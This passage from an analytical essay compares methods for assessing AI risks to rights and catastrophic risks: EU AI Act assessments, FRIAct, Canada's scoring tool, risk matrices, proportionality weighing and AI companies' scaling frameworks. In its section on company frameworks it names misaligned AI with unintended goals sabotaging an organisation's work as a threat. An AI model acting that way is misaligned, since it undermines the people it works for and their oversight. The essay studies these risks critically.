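- how they will use it, for how long and how often
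- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs.

They must then report the results to a national authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments published in July 2026 moved the date for this class of systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them. But organisations may refer to their existing data protection assessments, which EDRi warns could become a shortcut that limits the new assessments to privacy.

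Article 27 contains no formula and no score above which an organisation must stop. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also points out that Article 27's central provision, on risks of harm, covers effects on rights only indirectly. The provision requires organisations to assess what harm people may suffer, but the city could violate claimants' privacy without any of them noticing a loss.

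Elsewhere, the Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without saying how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare several readings:

- **Expected risk** multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. A grave but very unlikely harm can then count as minimal.
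- **Severity first** means judging severity, then estimating probability only for harms that are severe enough. A regulator who starts with probability instead would set aside terrible harms that are unlikely, and keep mild ones that are nearly certain.
- **Balancing** compares the expected harm with the benefits of the system's purpose, and the harm that regulation would prevent with what regulation would cost.

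They conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. It bans some uses of AI because they interfere so severely with people's rights, but makes exceptions for valuable purposes. For instance, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A benefit to health can therefore justify an intrusion, but the legislature has specified in advance which benefits count.

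Assessors can manipulate even the probability. Suppose the city's system wrongly stops payments in one claim out of 10,000. The probability of an error is 0.01% per claim, but a city with 50,000 claims a year should expect five errors, and the chance of at least one that year is over 99%. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least expose the choice. A company could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

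### Scoring each right separately

Since the law doesn't provide a method, lawyers and companies have proposed their own. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes rating each right separately, with labels rather than numbers. A benefit to one right cannot lower the rating for harm to another. The assessor must rate every right before considering whether a competing right or interest justifies the harm. The city would have to record a high risk of discrimination as high, even if faster payments helped most claimants. This prevents a favourable total from hiding a serious harm, although the later balancing still depends on judgement.

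*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, proposes a method called FRIAct, which also keeps rights separate but gives each one a number. Seven of the paper's ten authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the worked example is LoanLens, an invented AI system that helps a bank decide who gets a loan.

First, assessors answer a questionnaire about the system's design, data and human oversight. The answers produce a general risk score from 1 to 10, and a few unacceptable answers stop the assessment at once. For each right, assessors then score the intensity of a possible harm, the effort needed to remedy it and its likelihood, also from 1 to 10. LoanLens gets these results for human dignity:

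severity = (intensity 10 + effort 2) / 2 = 6

impact = severity 6 × likelihood 1 = 6

final score = 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5

The 31 is the questionnaire score of 3.1, rescaled. A system with a final score below 50 passes. From 50 to just under 75 it needs safeguards or monitoring, and at 75 or more the bank must rethink it. In the example, LoanLens passes easily on all nine rights, although a wrongful refusal is rated at the maximum intensity for five of them.

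FRIAct doesn't calculate a total across rights and has no rule for offsetting harm to one with benefit to another. Within each right, however, a low likelihood can offset any severity. If assessors consider a harm very rare, its likelihood is 1, so the impact can't exceed 10 and adds at most 7 points to the final score. The worst possible questionnaire result adds 30, for a total of 37. The system therefore passes before deployment even if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, unless an unacceptable answer stops the assessment. Cosentini and colleagues call their weights and thresholds arbitrary starting points, but changing the 30/70 split alone would not remove this problem, because multiplying by a low likelihood would still make the impact small.

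The example also counts human oversight three times. The bank's staff can overrule the AI, which lowers the questionnaire score, the effort needed to remedy a mistake and the likelihood of harm. If staff usually accepted the AI's recommendation, all three scores would be too low.

The choice of rights also matters. The questionnaire lists women, foreigners and people with disabilities as possible victims of bias, but the nine rights in the example do not include non-discrimination, privacy or data protection. In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) argue that assessors should consider how an interference appears to those affected as well as its objective effects. Consulting loan applicants might have led the assessors to add the missing rights.

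FRIAct builds on the earlier quantitative method in *Fundamental rights and artificial intelligence impact assessment* (Bertaina, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2025) and extends it to generative AI. Four people worked on both. Both methods are quantitative, while Mantelero prefers labels because numbers can suggest more precision than judgements about rights allow.

### Canada's single total

Canada's federal government does calculate a total score. Before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns points for risks related to the project, the technology, the data and the decision's effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment. Other questions assign points for safeguards.

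According to Mantelero (2024), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score only if safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum.

Suppose the city's system were a federal one and received 58% of the possible risk points. If its safeguards earned 79% of their points, its score would stay at 58%, in Level III, but if they earned 80%, it would fall to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3%, in Level II. One percentage point for safeguards could therefore determine whether a human must make the final decision, which Canada's rules require at Level III but not at Level II.

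Adding points also lets low scores on some questions offset high scores on unrelated ones. A system with a grave effect on equality could stay at a low level if its technology was simple and its data were not sensitive. The total is easier to defend for deciding how many checks a system needs than as a measure of its overall effect on rights. A low total would not show that the people the system treated unequally had received anything in return.

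### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

Many assessments combine severity and probability in a table called a risk matrix. For the city's system, severity could be the amount of benefit a claimant wrongly loses, with less than one month's worth counted as minor, one to 12 months' worth as serious, and more as grave. A probability below 1% is rare, 1% to 10% is possible, and anything higher is likely. Each cell contains the product of its severity and probability scores.

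| | Minor (1) | Serious (2) | Grave (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Possible (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 show only an order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Scoring a grave harm as 5 instead of 3 would preserve the order of severity, but it would raise the combined score of a rare, grave harm from 3 to 5, above the 4 for a possible, serious one. The ranking of the two risks would change without any new information about either.

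The table also gives very different risks the same score. A one-in-a-million chance of a grave loss scores the same as a 0.9% chance, which is 9,000 times as high. A likely but minor delay gets that score too.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In the table, a 0.9% chance of losing 60 months of benefits scores 3, while a 2% chance of losing two months scores 4. The expected losses are 0.54 months and 0.04 months, so the lower-scoring risk is more than 13 times as large. Cox found that when severe harms tend to be less probable, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Harms from AI often fit this pattern, since small errors happen every day and disasters are rare.

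Replacing the numbers with labels, as Mantelero does, avoids meaningless multiplication. However, dissimilar risks can still share a label, and someone still has to decide whether "grave but rare" means medium or high. A matrix can help a team choose which harms to investigate first, but a decision about a grave harm should rest on the best available estimates of its probability and consequences rather than on its cell in the matrix.

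### How courts weigh rights

Courts in Europe and many other countries use a test called *proportionality* when a government restricts a right. The government must have a legitimate aim, and the restriction must help achieve it. The restriction must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work equally well, and its benefit must be great enough to justify the intrusion.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy points out that the tests of suitability and necessity need no exchange rate between values. If another fraud check would catch as many cheats with less intrusion, it dominates the city's plan. Weighing begins only when protecting privacy better would mean catching less fraud. For that step, Alexy proposed a weight formula:

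*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right that the measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the right or public interest that it serves. *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the restricted right, and *I*₂ is how serious the loss to the other right or interest would be without the measure. Both score 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. *A* is the importance of each right or interest apart from the particular case. *R* is the reliability of the evidence, scored 1 if certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. If *W* is above 1, the restricted right outweighs the other right or interest. If *W* is below 1, the government may adopt the measure.

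SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection software in de Fine Licht and Folland's example, combined official records in a similar way. A court in The Hague ruled against it in 2020. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the software worked.

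The court didn't use Alexy's formula, but we can apply it to the invented city. Suppose that comparing everyone's records is a serious and certain intrusion, that the fraud would cause a moderate loss, and that the system will plausibly find it. If the two principles are equally important in the abstract, the result is

*W* = (4 × 1 × 1) / (2 × 1 × ½) = 4

Privacy takes priority. If the city instead checked only claims with a specific inconsistency, the intrusion might be moderate. If trials also showed that the checks reliably found fraud, *W* would be (2 × 1 × 1) / (2 × 1 × 1) = 1, a tie. Alexy holds that the legislature may choose in a tie.

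In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose applying proportionality to specific scenarios in assessments under the AI Act. Assessors would have to say what purpose a harm serves and whether a less harmful system could achieve it, which a risk matrix doesn't require.

### Whether courts are measuring the unmeasurable

Critics object that privacy and fraud prevention have no common measure, so nobody can divide one by the other. In a 1988 case about trade between American states, Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

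Defenders reply that courts compare degrees of interference rather than the values themselves. One of Alexy's examples is a law that makes tobacco companies print health warnings. The law interferes only lightly with their freedom to do business, while smoking seriously endangers health. One side obviously matters more, as it does when hay fever is compared with the freedom to choose a spouse, so a judge can see that the law is justified without knowing what business freedom in general is worth in units of health.

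This answers the objection when one interference is light and the other is serious. It is less convincing when both are serious, because the judge then needs "serious" to mean the same for privacy as for security. Alexy replies that judges grade both from the standpoint of the same constitution. That gives them a shared source of reasons, but two judges can still grade the same intrusion differently.

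The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If "light", "moderate" and "serious" interferences score 1, 2 and 4, a serious interference with merely plausible evidence ties with a moderate one that is certain. If they score 1, 2 and 3, the moderate one outweighs the serious one. Alexy doubles the score at each step because he thinks interferences become disproportionately harder to justify as they become more serious. This is a reasonable moral judgement, but it doesn't follow from the labels.

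Gasiola and colleagues suggest studying many rulings to infer how a court weighs different factors. This could reveal whether judges are consistent, whereas a single ruling shows only that one interference outweighed another in that case. Courts sometimes award money for violations of rights. For example, EU judges ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Such damages compensate for a past violation but don't permit the Commission to commit another.

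EU law also limits the weighing. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction on a right must respect its essence, so a measure that destroyed that essence would be unlawful however great the benefits. Courts have to decide what counts as the essence of each right.

### Harm that comes from many systems together

Suppose 200 cities buy their benefit systems from the same company. Each city could find that its own system treats claimants fairly, protects their data and leaves the final decision to an official. But once the company's competitors have closed, the contracts together let it raise prices, refuse outside inspection or change how the software interprets the rules for millions of people, which no single contract would have done.

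HUDERIA partly addresses the problem by having assessors consider whether a system, together with others that serve similar purposes, could contribute to wider harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each city could truthfully conclude that its own contract makes almost no difference. Adding up the 200 assessments would not help if the danger appeared only after the last competitor had gone.

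Article 27 is narrower still. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the provision doesn't require an assessment for every cloud contract, data-centre investment or partnership between AI companies, though these can determine who controls the technology. In Centralised, an invented future, every system might pass its assessment even if a single project controlled them all.

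The same paper recommends that organisations record which suppliers they depend on and how they could stop using them. A regulator would learn little about the concentration of power from one city's record, but could see from all 200 that the cities depended on the same supplier and had no alternative.

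## How AI companies' risk frameworks reach a decision

AI companies also assess their own systems, mainly for catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first framework for this in 2023, and the policy researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A company writing such a framework must choose which harms to include, how to judge each one, and how to use those judgements to decide whether to train or release a model.

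### Which harms count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, meaning "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, lists four threats:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons
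- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where a system with unintended goals could sabotage an organisation's work and make a later catastrophe more likely
- AI that automates research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) selects threats mainly by expected damage, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which the company sometimes estimates roughly and sometimes judges informally. AI must also add to the danger in a way that other technologies don't, and the scenario must be plausible given history. Sabotage qualifies even though it may not kill anyone directly, because it could make a global catastrophe more likely. Raising the chance of one from 2% to 3%, for example, would increase the expected harm by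 half.

The list does not include everyday harms to welfare or gradual losses of autonomy. Anthropic addresses some of these through its usage rules and research. According to its page on voluntary commitments, it also assesses harmful manipulation in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The list covers concentration of power under automated research, because a country or group that controlled such research could quickly gain a large advantage over everyone else.

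The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets stricter conditions for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It removed persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked, and said it would handle that risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

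These conditions make the frameworks more likely to cover sudden harms that a company can test for. The slow loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be hard to measure in a single model and would not be immediate, although it might become impossible to remedy. A dimension can therefore drop out of the assessment because it is hard to test, before anyone has decided how much it matters. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. This category covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

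### How a company judges each harm

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these can be to define. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in pace, AI-driven research was a plausible cause, and progress seemed likely to accelerate further.

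Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the overall gain is ninefold, and at twice the pace it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace. In July, Anthropic also clarified that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing, however large its contribution. The company reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is weak evidence of this.

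Anthropic examines a model's abilities and the safeguards around it, then rates the risk that remains, called the residual risk. The table combines the ratings in the February report with those from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
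| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. This makes the ratings hard to combine. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe and the four threats were independent, the total risk would be almost 4%, which many people would not call low. Anthropic's overall assessment in February was that each risk was low, which judges the threats separately instead of adding them up. The threats may also reinforce each other, since automated research could speed up the development of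 weapons.

A residual risk rating also depends on whether the safeguards work as the company believes. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The company found no evidence of misuse, but the February rating had relied partly on those filters. According to thezvi, Anthropic now thinks the risk at the time was low rather than very low.

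### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic distinguishes two measures of its contribution to risk. *Marginal risk* is the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. *Absolute risk* is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and safeguards similar to Anthropic's.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If one developer stopped, the risk would still be 8.6%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about one percentage point. If all ten continued for that reason, society would face a 9.6% risk that none of them had judged acceptable. The cities buying benefit systems from one supplier had the same problem.

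A company can still have a good reason to continue if its marginal risk is small. If nine reckless developers will go ahead regardless, the tenth might do more good by staying in business and improving safety methods that the others can copy. In the February report, Anthropic said that its low rating for new weapons held on both measures, so it did not need this argument there.

If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small marginal risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires it to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must both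 approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board and the Trust. Requiring the extra approvals lets more people block a decision, but the policy doesn't set a level of risk at which they should.

### The "societal cost-benefit test"

The policy also requires a *risk-benefit determination*, in which Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. In Anthropic's February report, this judgement follows two discussions that are not included in the four risk ratings.

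The first concerns acceleration. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help competitors with weaker safeguards build their own. Competitors can train on its models' answers, learn from leaks or attract investors who have seen that AI is profitable. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But Anthropic argues that speed could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring advanced AI before computing hardware is so plentiful that progress becomes even more abrupt. It concludes that it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers overall risk, and calls this a caveat that is difficult to analyse.

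The second discussion describes benefits that depend on Anthropic being a leading AI company. Anthropic can put extra effort into medicine and education, develop safety methods that competitors can afford to adopt, and inform governments about what AI can do. As evidence, the report cites discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofit organisations, more than 10,000 scientists who had used the company's research tools in the previous 28 days, and published methods for training and testing models. Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment of AI pass a "societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company able to do this work.

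The report doesn't give any weights or a total. Anthropic's reasoning needs something like

*B* + *A* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of the company's work, *A* is the effect of accelerating the field, *p* is the probability that its own systems cause a catastrophe and *L* is the loss if they do. Anthropic gives only a verbal rating for *p*. It doesn't estimate *B* or *L*, and says it does not know whether *A* is positive or negative. If *A* is a large negative number, the company could fail the test even with a very small *p*.

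Some of these benefits are what Keeney calls means. The leading position, for example, matters only for the better medicine or safer models it makes possible, so it should not count as a separate benefit. Safety research should count as a benefit only for its effect on other developers, because the lower risk ratings already reflect its effect on Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic also weighs benefits when it chooses safeguards. In its February report, it says that filters strict enough to prevent all help with new biological weapons could hold back useful life sciences research. The company was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would be worth what society would lose. Its "low" rating for new weapons is therefore partly the result of an earlier trade-off.

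By August, the rating for misalignment had risen from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, although cyberattacks are not among the policy's four threats. Benzinga adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The list of benefits had also grown and, according to thezvi, now included holding back a model with strong hacking abilities, refusing to allow some military and surveillance uses, and supporting safety laws. Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test.

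This could be correct, because if the benefits were far greater than the expected harm in February, the work could still pass after a large rise in risk. But a threefold rise in *p* would also triple the benefits needed to offset the expected harm, and readers can't tell how far the benefits exceeded that harm in February. Jones and Bostrom both calculate the risk at which their verdicts would change. Anthropic could publish a similar break-even figure, even as a wide range, so that readers could judge whether a move from "very low" to "low" mattered.

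### How other frameworks decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works more like a limit. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, it needs them during development too. An internal expert group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision. OpenAI doesn't say how small a risk has to be to count as sufficiently minimised. The limit can still slow a release. Axios reported in August 2026 that this was happening with OpenAI's Astra model because the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

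The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. This exception is narrower than a general appeal to marginal risk, but if several companies had the same one, each could relax its safeguards in turn while keeping them slightly stronger than the weakest competitor's.

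Once a model reaches a critical capability, Google DeepMind's framework requires a case that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack. If the model would, and no safeguard could prevent this, Meta would stop development. If the model would significantly help with such an attack but not make it possible, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" makes the test one of marginal risk, because a model that offers only what criminals can already get elsewhere would pass.

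The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes deciding whether risks are acceptable a separate step. Developers who sign it (Meta declined) must define their own tiers of risk in advance, at least partly by what a model can do, and include a tier that their models have not yet reached. They then decide, allowing a margin for error, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If not, they must reduce the risk before going ahead. The code has no formula for judging the overall risk.

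Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes. OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

| Framework | Welfare | Autonomy | Catastrophic risk | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A benefit, described in words | Not a separate category | Rated for each threat, then weighed against benefits | Part of the threat from automated research |
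| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not weighed against risk | Persuasion removed | A limit on residual risk | Not a separate category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not weighed against risk | Manipulation, if it could cause severe harm | A limit on residual risk | Not a separate category |
| Meta, February 2025 | Named as the purpose of AI, not scored | Not a separate category | A limit on what a model uniquely enables | Not a separate category |
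| EU code, July 2025 | Harm to public health counts as a risk | Manipulation counts as a risk | A limit on each risk and on overall risk | One of many risks to consider |

Applied to the three invented futures, a safety floor of 50 with no other test excludes Fast, as before, but treats Paced, where power is widely shared, and Centralised, where one project has control, as equally acceptable. These gaps are not a fault in a framework meant only to prevent disasters, but they are a reason not to treat a company's approval of a model as an overall judgement of where AI is heading.

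### Whether the evidence supported the rating

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's older tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five people first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four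 switched to "unlikely" and one never answered the question directly. METR worried that following up only on the alarming answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because AI could not yet fully automate research. METR argued that progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran every experiment while humans only chose the direction.

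Nevertheless, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. So the rating was probably right, but outsiders needed evidence from elsewhere to confirm it. This is a problem for future ratings, because a company has to decide about a new model before it has months of public use to draw on.

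Anthropic used different evidence in August. According to thezvi, one test measured how many difficult problems from the company's past research a model could diagnose. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company also estimated that AI had made its research faster, though less than twice as fast. This evidence partly answers METR because it covers acceleration as well as full automation. But Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

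METR's review did not cover biological weapons, the benefits or the cost-benefit test. It was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not remove anything, and METR wants to end the veto.

### Who judges the benefits

A company that assesses its own benefits has a conflict of interest. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares on the stock market for more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the day after critics condemned it in a public statement in November 2026. Nobody at the company can consider whether to continue without knowing what stopping would cost. In a review of the August conclusion, thezvi sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits but thinks Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about them.

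Outside review only partly addresses this. Anthropic must obtain it only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request a review, but had not done so for the August report. Reviewers must address, among other topics, the quality of the reasoning and ways to reduce risk, but they need not assess the benefits separately. Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, Anthropic will effectively be assessing its own work.

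In its defence, Anthropic says that no established organisations yet do this kind of work, and that publishing its reasoning lets others find mistakes. METR's review shows that this can work. Anthropic also knows more about its models than any outsider, so an assessment that excluded it would be worse. These are reasons for Anthropic to supply the evidence, but they do not show that it should also decide how much the benefits are worth to people who would bear the risk.

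Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on AI safety, safety laws, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of benefits. It covers more of the four dimensions than the risk reports do and includes some measured results. For example, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. However, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not require anyone to use these findings in the risk-benefit determination.

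### Fixed limits or room for judgement

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment and instead recommends the strongest safeguards for the whole industry. Anthropic supports these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them alone.

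The first argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. A fixed limit can also encourage dishonesty. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had a reason not to admit it. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, but came to think that openly admitting these constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep.

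Fixed lists of safeguards also become outdated. Anthropic found it too rigid to specify controls for models that did not yet exist, and now asks what a developer would have to show to make a strong argument for safety. This is sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work. But people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and that is harder to check than whether a company has installed a required control.

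Critics reply that a commitment is useful precisely when the company would prefer to break it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on thezvi, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The company revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, changing the threshold for automated research twice and the one for new weapons once. If a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it, the threshold gives outsiders little assurance. Still, these changes may all be improvements, and METR's criticism shows why definitions need work.

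Anthropic's policy still sets some conditional limits. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall level of protection or delay. Neither rule covers the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so the policy leaves that decision to judgement.

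That judgement can still produce caution. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Earlier that month, Anthropic had activated part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The pause is evidence that a company may stop releases without a fixed promise to do so. But the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, and pausing releases does not remove the danger from models used inside the company. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for its own work, had no plans to release it, and was not slowing development broadly.

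### The opposite verdict on the same company

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a statement saying Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about the technology. The organisers also criticise Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal.

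This conclusion and that of the cost-benefit test could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because a company can be unsafe and still leave the world better off than if only its competitors remained. Anthropic compares the world as it is with one in which it is no longer a leading developer, while the signatories judge it by what a responsible company would do. Someone who applies the signatories' standard need not accept that other companies' recklessness excuses Anthropic.

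The two sides also look at different risks. The ratings in Anthropic's reports cover its existing models, including those it uses internally, while the statement concerns what the company is trying to build. Someone could accept every rating in the August report and still sign the statement, because today's models could pose a low risk and their successors a high one. The number of signatures can't show which risk matters more. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about how to weigh progress against danger, even though they reached the same verdict on Anthropic.

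Even if the two sides used the same standard and considered the same risks, they would still disagree, because they would have to estimate what would happen without Anthropic. Its marginal risk could be negative if its research and example make other developers much safer, since the world would then be more dangerous if it stopped. But if its main effect is to make everyone race faster, it adds more danger than its own models do. Anthropic's February report treats the safety effect as a benefit and the racing effect as a caveat, and the verdict depends on which is larger.
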